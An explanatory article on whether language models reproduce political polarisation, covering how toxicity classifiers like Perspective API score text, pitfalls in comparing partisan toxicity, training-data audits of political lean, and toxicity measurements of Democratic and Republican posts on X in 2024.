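# Political polarisation in language model outputs: training data and uneven toxicity across viewpoints

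## Political division, toxicity scores and personas

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from large collections of human writing, much of it political, including news sites, party platforms, comment threads and social media arguments. Researchers have therefore asked whether models reproduce the divisions among the people who wrote that text, and especially whether they write more hostile text when they speak as one political side, or about one. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns Democrats and Republicans, so it may not apply to countries with more parties or different political disputes.

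### Disagreement and dislike

Political scientists use "polarisation" for two different things. Ideological polarisation is the distance between political groups in the positions they hold. Two neighbours are ideologically far apart if one wants the government to pay for everybody's health care and the other wants it out of health care altogether, but they may still be friendly. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side, whatever the distance on issues. Two colleagues who want nearly the same tax rates show it if they refuse to eat lunch together because they vote for different parties.

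Scholars once used "polarisation" mainly to mean disagreement over policy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) has traced their shift towards accounts built on emotion. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, described Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded, and who would rather not socialise across party lines. The Knight Foundation's *Fear and Loathing in American Politics* (2020) left open whether ordinary voters have also moved apart on policy, and attributed the dislike to group identity: people feel warmly towards their own group (the ingroup) and think worse of the group they set it against (the outgroup), even when the groups are based on something trivial.

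Disagreement and dislike can move in opposite directions. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, compared comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal and conservative commenters moved further apart ideologically while their comments grew less hostile. The researchers measured affective polarisation by the comments' hostility and toxicity. Text is often the only evidence available, but it is an imprecise measure of attitudes. Someone can express a lot of distrust without using a rude word, as in "I would rather my son did not marry one of them", and two friends in the same party can share an obscene joke without distrusting each other.

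### Training stages and personas

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage drawn from a huge body of text, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets, polite or foul. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as one party's speeches.

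Post-training covers the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted outputs. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Post-training also produces refusals, in which the model declines a request. The chatbots most people know have all been post-trained, so when one writes politely about politics, its politeness may have little to do with its pretraining text.

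A persona is an identity that a prompt tells the model to speak as, such as a Republican politician, and it requires no extra training. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built personas of American Twitter users with two kinds of prompt. The short kind gave the model only a political leaning between −1 (a Harris or Biden supporter) and 1 (a Trump supporter). The long kind replaced the number with a real user's name, biography and 30 tweets. Both can produce "a Republican", but the long kind gives the model much more to imitate, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Other researchers, including Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, name a famous person instead.

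### How a toxicity score works

In this research, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Studies can generate hundreds of thousands of outputs, too many for people to read, so researchers score them with a toxicity classifier, a program that learns from human ratings. They have most often used Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study it.

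An early project by Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation shows how toxicity scores can be produced. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Attacks made up only about 1 per cent of a random sample, too few to learn from, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, which gave them about 116,000 comments. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. If seven out of ten said yes, the comment's label was 0.7. A program then learned to predict the labels from the wording alone, and its score for a new comment is a forecast of the share of workers who would call it an attack. The forecasts were about as good as the pooled judgement of three workers. The workers agreed with one another only moderately, at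 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Perspective is built the same way on a larger scale. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), three to ten raters judge each comment, and six votes out of ten give a label of 0.6. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) trained a newer version on 38 million rated records, heavily weighted towards English. This version returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and Perspective also offers separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack.

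Jigsaw's official definition of toxicity, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, is "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters required a comment to meet only half of this definition, so a rater could mark it as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. People also differ in what they find toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

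In *RealToxicityPrompts*, an early large test of toxicity in language models, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) interpreted a score of 0.6 as a 60% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation because Jigsaw calibrated against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. Their argument seems stronger. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a comment at 0.9 is not three times as rude as one at 0.3.

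Perspective may also be less reliable on text generated by language models. When three members of the Gehman team rated samples by hand, their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for human-written web text and 0.65 for text generated by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model.

Comparisons of toxicity scores are more reliable than absolute levels. If the same version of the classifier scores both sides' texts, any distortion in its scale affects both, and the difference can still be meaningful. The toxicity gap is this difference in measured toxicity between two political viewpoints under the same conditions. It is informative only if the classifier treats both sides alike, which is a separate problem. The version matters because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the *RealToxicityPrompts* material with a later version,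 in which the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent. Such checks will soon be impossible because the service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Averages and thresholds

Researchers usually report toxicity either as a mean score over all texts or as the share of texts above a threshold. Nudo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, and about 5 per cent of replies from the real Twitter users in their sample exceeded it.

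The mean score and the share of replies above a threshold can rank two personas differently. Suppose ten replies in the voice of party A are all mildly scornful and score 0.3, while nine replies in the voice of party B score 0.1 and the tenth scores 0.9. Party A has the higher mean (0.30 against 0.18), but party B has the higher share above 0.6 (one in ten against none). Real political text looks more like party B's. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) found in *F*** You Biden* that the median post on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election scored below 0.15 on both sides, while a small number of very toxic posts scored far higher. The mean of such data depends heavily on a few texts.

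The choice of threshold also matters. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, while others use 0.7, often without giving a reason. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, warned in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) that this choice "can drastically change results" when comparing groups. A gap that appears at 0.5 but not at 0.7 reflects a difference in moderately toxic text rather than in the most toxic text.

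Some studies report the worst of several tries, which makes models look much more toxic than an average does. Gehman and colleagues had each model continue the same sentence opening 25 times. They reported the highest toxicity score of the 25, averaged over openings ("expected maximum toxicity"), and the chance that at least one continuation scored 0.5 or above ("toxicity probability"). For GPT-2, with harmless openings, that chance was 48 per cent. A model that wrote something toxic only 2.6 per cent of the time would reach the same figure if every try carried the same independent risk. Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered GPT-2's figure to 23 per cent, and further training on toxic ones raised it to 77 per cent.

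Measures with the same name can differ. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a "toxicity probability", but describes it as the average score in per cent, so its numbers are not comparable with the older ones.

### Speaking as a side, about a side, and refusing

Studies of political toxicity measure at least three things that are easy to confuse. The first is how toxic a model is when speaking *as* a side, which researchers measure by giving it a Republican persona and then a Democratic one and scoring what it writes on the same topics. The second is how toxic it is when writing *about* Republicans and about Democrats. The third is how readily it flags or refuses hostility *towards* each side, which researchers measure by showing it the same insult aimed at each party and recording which version it flags as abuse, or by asking it to write both versions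 and recording which it refuses.

Suppose a model plays Republicans who are furious, mostly at Democrats. One researcher could report that the model makes Republicans look hateful, another that it produces hatred of Democrats, and both would be right. It therefore matters whether a study measures hostility from a group or toward it. Among real users, Singh and colleagues found that the party whose supporters wrote the more toxic posts was not the party whose posts drew the more toxic replies.

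Refusals also lower average toxicity scores. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 insulting paragraphs about each party. Every paragraph the model writes scores 0.5 and every polite refusal scores 0.05. The model refuses 80 of the requests about Democrats and 20 of those about Republicans. With refusals included, the average is 0.14 for Democrats and 0.41 for Republicans. Without them, both averages are 0.5. Deshpande and colleagues dealt with this by reporting how often ChatGPT answered alongside the toxicity of its answers.

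Political lean is a matter of whose positions a text or model favours, and it is separate from toxicity. "I would raise the top rate of income tax to pay for child care, though I can see why small employers worry about it" leans left and is civil. "Both parties are full of morons, and anyone too stupid to meet in the middle deserves what they get" is centrist and abusive. Researchers therefore measure lean and toxicity with separate tools. Nudo and colleagues used a classifier to label each reply as pro-Democratic, neutral or pro-Republican, and Perspective to score its toxicity. Wang and colleagues scored lean by comparing a comment's words and phrases with those that each party uses in congressional speeches. They also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT tended to favour Democratic positions. That finding does not show whether ChatGPT is ruder when it adopts a Republican persona, or whether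 it is ruder when it writes about Republicans.

Unequal toxicity can do harm in several ways. Social scientists have begun to use models as stand-ins for voters, and Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Anyone who learned about Republicans from such output would get a false picture of them. Singh and colleagues cite a preregistered trial during the 2024 election in which more exposure to hostile partisan content on X increased affective polarisation, and a model that readily writes such content for one side adds to the supply. If a platform uses a model to remove abuse, and the model detects insults against one party more readily than the same insults against the other, the platform protects some users more than others because of how they vote.

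## Why a model trained on divided text might reproduce the division

The main reason to expect a toxicity gap comes from the arithmetic of pretraining, and it would apply to any divided text, political or not. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gave probability q to the piece that really came next, the penalty is −log q, which is zero if q was 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over the whole corpus.

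### The likelihood argument

In an invented example, 8 per cent of the replies that follow a certain kind of opening in a corpus are insults. If a model gives insults a probability of q, its average penalty in training is −0.08 log q − 0.92 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, that comes to 0.332 for q = 0.02, 0.279 for q = 0.08 and 0.334 for q = 0.20. The penalty is lowest when q is exactly 0.08, the rate in the corpus, so the model is penalised for predicting insults too rarely as well as too often.

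The same result holds for any number of possible continuations. The average penalty is the sum of two terms. The first is fixed and depends only on how unpredictable the corpus is. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's and is zero only when the two match. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use this in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* to argue that base models approach the distribution of human writing, though only in an idealised limit where the data are representative and training has fully converged.

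The model learns a separate set of probabilities for each context, so its rate of insults can vary with the context. If the text that follows one party's cues in the corpus is more hostile than the text that follows the other's, a model that predicts the corpus perfectly will also write more hostile text after that party's cues. The direction and size of the gap depend entirely on the corpus.

To reproduce the division, a model has to infer which side a text comes from, because documents rarely carry a label. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed with a toy encyclopedia that a model can do this without labels. A third of the encyclopedia's imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote what. Halfway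 through a new article, the network's internal state was enough to identify the type of author 98 per cent of the time, and the articles it generated fell into the three types in roughly equal numbers. Each article was consistent with its author's beliefs even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, so inferring the type of author from the first half of an article helped the network predict the second half.

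Real models learn to detect an author's party in a similar way. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta. When asked for the author's party, the model was right only 64.4 per cent of the time, partly because many of the tweets had no partisan content. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations ranked them correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contain more information about an author's party than the model's direct answers do.

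Several general accounts of language models suggest that a model trained on divided text will reproduce the division. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing characters drawn from its training text, and attribute its capacity for disagreeable ones to a corpus that covers human behaviour "good and bad". In their view, the chatbot has no authentic voice beneath these characters, so an abusive partisan reply reflects the characters in the corpus rather than the model's own politics. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly argue that to predict how a forum thread continues, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and writing styles, though they are unsure how much of a finished assistant's behaviour this explains. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues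 (2022) argued that the bias in GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, was a fine-grained set of patterns tied to different groups rather than a single slant, and that suitable prompts could elicit these patterns one at a time.

In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to partisan hostility. After eliciting severe abuse of both Democrats and Republicans from language models, they described "a vicious cycle" in which models "perhaps" pick up such hostility from the internet and bad actors then use the models to polarise people further. If that output ends up online, later models could learn from it too. Dutta and colleagues did not test their hypothesis. They did not examine any training data, and they printed a few examples for each party without comparing rates.

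### How much text a side writes, and how toxic it is

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that training collections contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and that the political stances in them correlate with those of the models. This does not establish that the imbalance also produces a toxicity gap.

In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000 left-wing documents, 5 per cent of them toxic, and 500 right-wing documents, 8 per cent of them toxic. (Later figures that build on this example are also invented.) The corpus contains more toxic left-wing documents (50) than toxic right-wing ones (40), but an ideal model writes toxic text 5 per cent of the time with a clear left-wing cue and 8 per cent of the time with a clear right-wing cue. Adding 500 more right-wing documents of the same kind makes the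 sides equal in size but leaves these rates unchanged. Only the model's behaviour without a cue changes. Its toxicity rises from 6.0 to 6.5 per cent, and it sounds right-wing more often.

In their work on voting, Argyle and colleagues similarly separated how people of a given background vote from how common that background is in the training data. A model can be right about how each group votes but wrong about the groups' proportions, which a researcher can correct by choosing how many personas of each kind to run.

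The amount of text does matter when the cue is vague. Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, weighted by how well each fits the context:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context and z is the state of the unseen speaker, including beliefs and emotions. If the context leaves a 70 per cent chance that the speaker is on the right, the invented corpus gives a toxicity of 7.1 per cent. If the same chance applies to the left, the figure is 5.9 per cent. The gap is then 1.2 percentage points instead of 3, even though the model is predicting perfectly. Changing the ratio of left to right text in the corpus can also change these probabilities, and therefore what the model produces from a vague prompt. A study that uses weak political hints should therefore find a smaller gap than one that uses strong hints, and that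 smaller gap is a poor measure of how far apart the two sides' texts are.

Another exception occurs when the training data has only a few documents from one side. A real model may then learn that side's habits badly and fill the gaps with patterns from other text. This problem comes from the shortage of documents, and more text from the other side would not cause it.

### Text by a party and text about it

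A prompt such as "You are a Republican" uses a label that Republicans apply to themselves and that their opponents apply to them, probably just as often. The training text containing that label includes speeches and posts by party members, but also parodies, invented quotations and articles that collect the worst things members have said. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the text associated with the label is by members, and 5 per cent of that is toxic, while the other 40 per cent is hostile portrayal, and 20 per cent of that is toxic. A model that matches this corpus exactly learns a toxicity rate of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 per cent, and so portrays the party's members as more than twice as toxic as they are.

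*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether this sort of contamination happens. The researchers recruited 3,200 people and asked some to answer questions as themselves and others to answer as they imagined a member of another group would. They then had four chat models answer as members of the same groups and checked which set of human answers the models' answers more closely resembled. On questions where identity bears on the answer, such as immigration, the models' answers as a non-binary person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to non-binary people's own answers in 32 of 48 comparisons. For a person with impaired vision, the imitations were significantly closer in 27. One model's answer about immigration began by saying the speaker could not "visually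 observe" the border, which is what a sighted person imagines a blind person would mention.

The effect was uneven. For White people it appeared in only 15 of the 48 comparisons on those questions, but in 23 of 24 on a question about what it is like to belong to the group. The researchers suspect that models misportray groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. They did not test political parties, but parties seem like obvious candidates, since each party's supporters constantly talk about the other. This could produce a toxicity gap only if one party were portrayed with hostility more often, or more harshly, than the other.

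One way to test whether hostile portrayal makes a persona toxic is to replace the party label with a real person's own posts, as in the long prompts that Nudo and colleagues used. If hostile portrayal is the cause, the persona's toxicity should fall towards the real person's level. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson made a similar change to demographic labels. They found that replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers closer to what group members really said, though not all the way.

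### Why real models depart from the ideal

No model fully minimises its training penalty. A network of limited size cannot store every kind of speaker, so it may keep the broad differences between parties and lose the variety within them, which would make each persona more typical of its party than most members are. Limited size cannot be the only cause, however. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated survey respondents with real ones and reports that party explained several times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was the most extreme of the three models tested. However, it answered all the questions in one go, which may have encouraged consistency, and the answers were opinions, not insults.

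Developers also filter their data before pretraining, so a model learns the distribution of the text that remains. If a filter removed 80 per cent of the toxic documents on each side of the invented corpus, the left's toxicity rate would fall from 5 to about 1.0 per cent and the right's from 8 to about 1.7, shrinking the gap from 3 percentage points to 0.7. A filter that detects one side's insults better than the other's could widen the gap or reverse it.

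Post-training probably moves a model furthest from reproducing its training text, because it stops rewarding the model for matching what people wrote. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on ordinary English conversation, using a score that reaches 1 when generated and human text are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot logs, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025), Lyman, Hepner and colleagues gave 12 open models unfinished statements in which a speaker liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group. A third of the statements expressed dislike, and the base models wrote something negative about a third of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for the post-trained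 models.

Post-training can also have the opposite effect, by replacing varied speakers with a few stock ones. Sources disagree about the cause. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson say the pretraining penalty itself flattens groups, because it rewards the more likely output. That seems wrong in the ideal case, since the penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the whole spread of answers, including rare ones. All four models they tested had also received further training as chatbots, so their experiment could not separate the effects of the two stages. Kang and colleagues attribute most of the loss of variety to post-training, and their paired comparison supports this.

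Outputs also depend on a sampling setting called temperature, T, which most systems have. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the model draws from the probabilities it learned, and lower values make the likeliest outputs more likely still. If a toxic reply is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the invented rates of 5 and 8 per cent to about 0.3 and 0.8 per cent. At the same temperature, if 70 per cent of a party holds an opinion, its personas express that opinion 84 per cent of the time. Temperature could therefore explain why one researcher finds that a model exaggerates partisans' opinions and another finds that it understates their rudeness.

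The persona prompt can distort the result. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes simulated Americans, built from real survey respondents, who favoured their own party over the other more strongly than the respondents did. Deleting the line that stated a persona's dislike of the other party reduced this preference to the human level. The party label apparently implied the dislike already, so the full prompt included it twice.

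### What each explanation predicts

If models faithfully reflect their corpus, a base model given a clear cue should show the same toxicity gap as its training text. Making one side's training text more toxic should make that side's persona more toxic, while adding more text of the same toxicity should make little difference. The persona may still be ruder than real party members if the corpus contains many hostile portrayals of them, as in the 11 per cent example, so a comparison with real people cannot by itself show that a model has distorted its data.

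If a model amplifies people's salient traits, which Nudo and colleagues call "generative exaggeration", its personas should be more toxic than the people they imitate when both reply to the same posts. A model can exaggerate both sides equally. If it doubled the invented rates, from 5 to 10 per cent for the left and from 8 to 16 per cent for the right, the gap in percentage points would double, but the right would still be 1.6 times as toxic as the left. To show that a model treats one side worse, a study has to compare each side with its own human baseline.

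If filtering or later training has suppressed hostility that was in the original text, the toxicity gap between viewpoints should be smaller in the model's output than in human writing. If post-training is responsible, the gap should be larger in the base model than in the finished one, and it may return when a prompt gets around the model's refusals.

These processes can occur together and offset each other. If a chatbot's personas are exactly as toxic as real partisans, the model may be reflecting its training data, or it may have exaggerated the hostility before post-training reduced it. The most useful comparison gives people, a base model and its post-trained version the same task, as Lyman and colleagues did. They built personas of 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans, then had the models make the same lists as each persona.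 Both the people and the base models used negative words more often for Republicans, and post-training greatly reduced the difference, which fits reflection followed by suppression. The base models also exaggerated somewhat, as they were more negative overall than the people, and post-training overcorrected. But the lists measure what people of all parties say about each party, so they don't show whether a model is more hostile when it speaks as a Republican or as a Democrat.

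## What training data and online political speech contain

Whether a model that faithfully reflects its training text would show a toxicity gap depends on what that text contains. Researchers can examine the text only when a developer publishes it, and the developers of the best-known chatbots have not. Audits of published collections measure either the political lean of the documents or their toxicity. The most important figure is how toxic each side's text is, and it has to come from studies of what people write online, mostly on X and Reddit.

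### How far the corpora lean

Ceron and colleagues examined six collections of text used to train three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their training data do not overlap. The largest collection is about four terabytes. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from it and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out code and mathematics, and then removed documents not in English.

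Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), positions, and what a document covered or left out. If only one model reported a lean, the document received that label. If they reported opposite leans, it received Gemma's label.

| Collection | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model's stances (95% interval) |
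|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
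| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

On average, 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. The higher ratio of 6.28 to one comes from post-training data, where political documents were even rarer.

The pair of models that labelled the documents missed left-leaning ones more often than right-leaning ones. On 2,923 human-rated news articles, they identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and usually labelled the rest neutral. They did better on 145 documents from OLMo's data, identifying 89 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 81 per cent of the left-leaning ones. The true imbalance is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. If the news-article rates held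 throughout Dolma 3, correcting for missed documents alone would raise its left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25.

False positives are harder to correct for. The models assigned a political lean to 14 per cent of the neutral news articles. Their false-positive rate across Dolma 3 must be lower, because they assigned a lean to only 6 per cent of all its documents. But most of the corpus is apolitical, so even a 1 per cent false-positive rate would account for about a sixth of the documents they labelled political.

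The researchers also checked the imbalance by source. Of the left- or right-leaning documents they could match to a news outlet of known lean, 80 to 86 per cent came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence of an imbalance than it seems, because their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so an outlet picked from it at random would be left-leaning 79 per cent of the time.

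### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the training data with those in the models' answers. They gave each model 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, each in 72 wordings, and sampled 30 answers to every wording. They used the answers to score each model from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour) on eight policy issues, such as expanding welfare or restricting migration. GPT-5.4 mini labelled training documents as supporting or opposing the same eight policies, which gave each corpus a comparable set of scores. The correlation between the corpus scores and the model scores was 0.88 on average.

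Each of those correlations is calculated from eight data points, which is why the intervals in the table are so wide. Pythia's result is compatible with no correlation, partly because so many of its answers were invalid. A correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if a model's scores were all exactly half of its corpus's.

A more serious problem is that the eight issues are not eight independent tests. Four are left-wing policies and four are right-wing, and every corpus on balance supports the first four and opposes the others. Any left-leaning model will therefore correlate well with any left-leaning corpus. The scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2's answers would fit Pythia's training data about as well as they fit its own. The result is good evidence that open models and their data lean the same way, but poor evidence that the contents of one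 corpus shaped one model. The researchers themselves describe the link as an association.

All of this measures political lean rather than hostility. The audit's one finding that may bear on toxicity is that the two sides' documents differ in subject. Left-leaning documents more often concern minority rights, renewable energy and housing, while right-leaning ones more often concern taxation, Christianity, guns and abortion law. If some subjects attract more abuse than others, the two sides' texts could differ in toxicity even if their authors were equally prone to hostility.

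### Where the toxic text is

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) included an early audit of GPT-2's training data and OpenWebText, an open imitation of it. Each has about 8 million documents. Gehman and colleagues scored the documents for toxicity and counted those scoring 0.5 or more as toxic. In OpenWebText, documents from news sites with a reputation for factual unreliability were much more likely to be toxic than documents from reliable sites.

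Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries*, studied Twitter in nine countries and had reliability ratings of news outlets for six of them, including the United States. In all six, users on the right linked to less reliable outlets than users on the left did. Together with the previous finding, this suggests that right-leaning news text in a web corpus could be more toxic than left-leaning news text. But neither team tested this inference, which combines results from different bodies of text and different sets of ratings.

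Most toxic web text has little to do with party politics. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) audited 3 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used in pretraining, and from two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb. It classed 4.1 per cent of Common Crawl, 3.9 per cent of FineWeb and 2.11 per cent of C4 as toxic. More than half of the toxic share in Common Crawl was sexual content. "Ideological harm", the category that sounds closest to political hostility, covered 0.24 per cent of pages. A corpus's overall toxicity is therefore a very poor guide to its partisan hostility, and a filter that lowers toxicity may mainly be removing sexual content.

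Online discussions where partisans argue also contribute little text. According to *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), which covers more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, homepages, news articles and blogs make up over 65 per cent of the documents, while conversation is sparse. Adult sites and online communities had the highest share of toxic content.

The toxicity of a source may not predict how toxic it makes a model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained models on the Pile with one source missing at a time. Leaving out social media, 1.2 per cent of the text, made almost no difference to how much toxic text the model generated. Leaving out books, about 7 per cent, lowered the toxicity measures by 6 per cent on average, and leaving out OpenWebText lowered them by 5 per cent. Leaving out Wikipedia raised them by 4 per cent. Some of these changes are within the margin of error,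 so their exact order doesn't mean much. Still, novels contain plenty of insults, so social media shouldn't be assumed to be the main place a model learns them.

None of these audits measures the rate of toxic text in each side's documents, which the likelihood argument depends on. Social media speech is an imperfect substitute because the web corpora contain so little conversation. Researchers also use it as the human baseline for judging simulated partisans.

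### Democrats and Republicans on X in 2024

Singh and colleagues analysed 261,501 original posts and about 2.4 million direct replies from the 2024 American election campaign. They used GPT-4o mini to label the posts by party and Perspective to score their toxicity. The median toxicity score was 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.129 for Democratic-leaning ones.

The effect size, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.014. For a randomly chosen pair of posts, one Republican-leaning and one Democratic-leaning, Cliff's delta is the chance that the Republican post scores higher for rudeness minus the chance that the Democratic one does. It would be 0 if the two groups were alike and 1 if every Republican post outscored every Democratic one. If ties are ignored, a delta of 0.014 means the Republican post scores higher 50.7 per cent of the time, so guessing the parties from rudeness alone would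 be barely better than tossing a coin.

The difference is nonetheless highly significant, with a p-value below one in a million. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if the groups were the same, and it depends heavily on the amount of data. With n posts on each side, chance typically moves Cliff's delta by about √(2/(3n)). For 1,000 posts a side that is 0.026, so a delta of 0.014 would be unremarkable. For 100,000 a side it is 0.0026, and the same 0.014 is more than five times what chance usually produces. The gap probably isn't zero, but it is too small to matter for most purposes. The calculation also assumes that all posts are independent. Posts by the same account are not, so the true uncertainty is greater than the p-value implies.

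Replies were more toxic when they crossed party lines. Under Republican posts, replies by Democrats had a median toxicity of 0.263 and replies by Republicans 0.164. Under Democratic posts, replies by Republicans had a median of 0.237 and replies by Democrats 0.156. The effect sizes, 0.193 and 0.162, were more than ten times the effect size for the difference between the parties' own posts, but they still count as small. A cross-party reply scores higher than a same-party reply about 60 per cent of the time.

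Some of that difference may come from the labelling. GPT-4o mini inferred each replier's party from the original post, the reply and the replier's biography, and its instructions listed anger at one party as a sign that the replier belonged to the other. A reply to a Democratic post was therefore more likely to be labelled "Republican" if it was insulting. Each user got the label that most of their replies had received, which helps for people who replied often but not for those who replied once.

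Accounts labelled Republican sent 756,671 replies to Democratic posts, far more than the 205,607 that accounts labelled Democratic sent to Republican posts. This imbalance is why Democratic posts drew more toxic replies overall (a median of 0.199 against 0.178), even though Democrats were, if anything, slightly ruder in cross-party replies. About 65 per cent of Republican replies went to the other side, compared with 44 per cent of Democratic ones. Weighting each party's medians by reply volume gives an average of roughly 0.21 for Republicans and 0.20 for Democrats, so Republicans look very slightly ruder across all their replies. A model trained on such threads could learn either the cross-party pattern or the overall one, depending on whether its context shows who is being answered.

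Comparisons of toxicity can depend as much on the choice of statistic as on the choice of text. Xu (2024), in *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter*, analysed 25 million replies to tweets about COVID-19 and concluded that left-leaning users received much more toxic replies. The difference was in the maximum toxicity, which a few extreme cases can determine, and the medians did not differ significantly. Xu also inferred the recipients' political lean from news links in the replies, which may better indicate the lean of the people replying.

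### The subject changes the gap

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, analysed a different part of the same X collection, 726,566 original posts from the five weeks around election day. They also used a different tool, OpenAI's moderation model, which flagged 21.4 per cent of right-leaning posts, 18.9 per cent of left-leaning posts and 4.0 per cent of neutral posts. The gap between neutral and left-leaning posts was about six times the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning posts.

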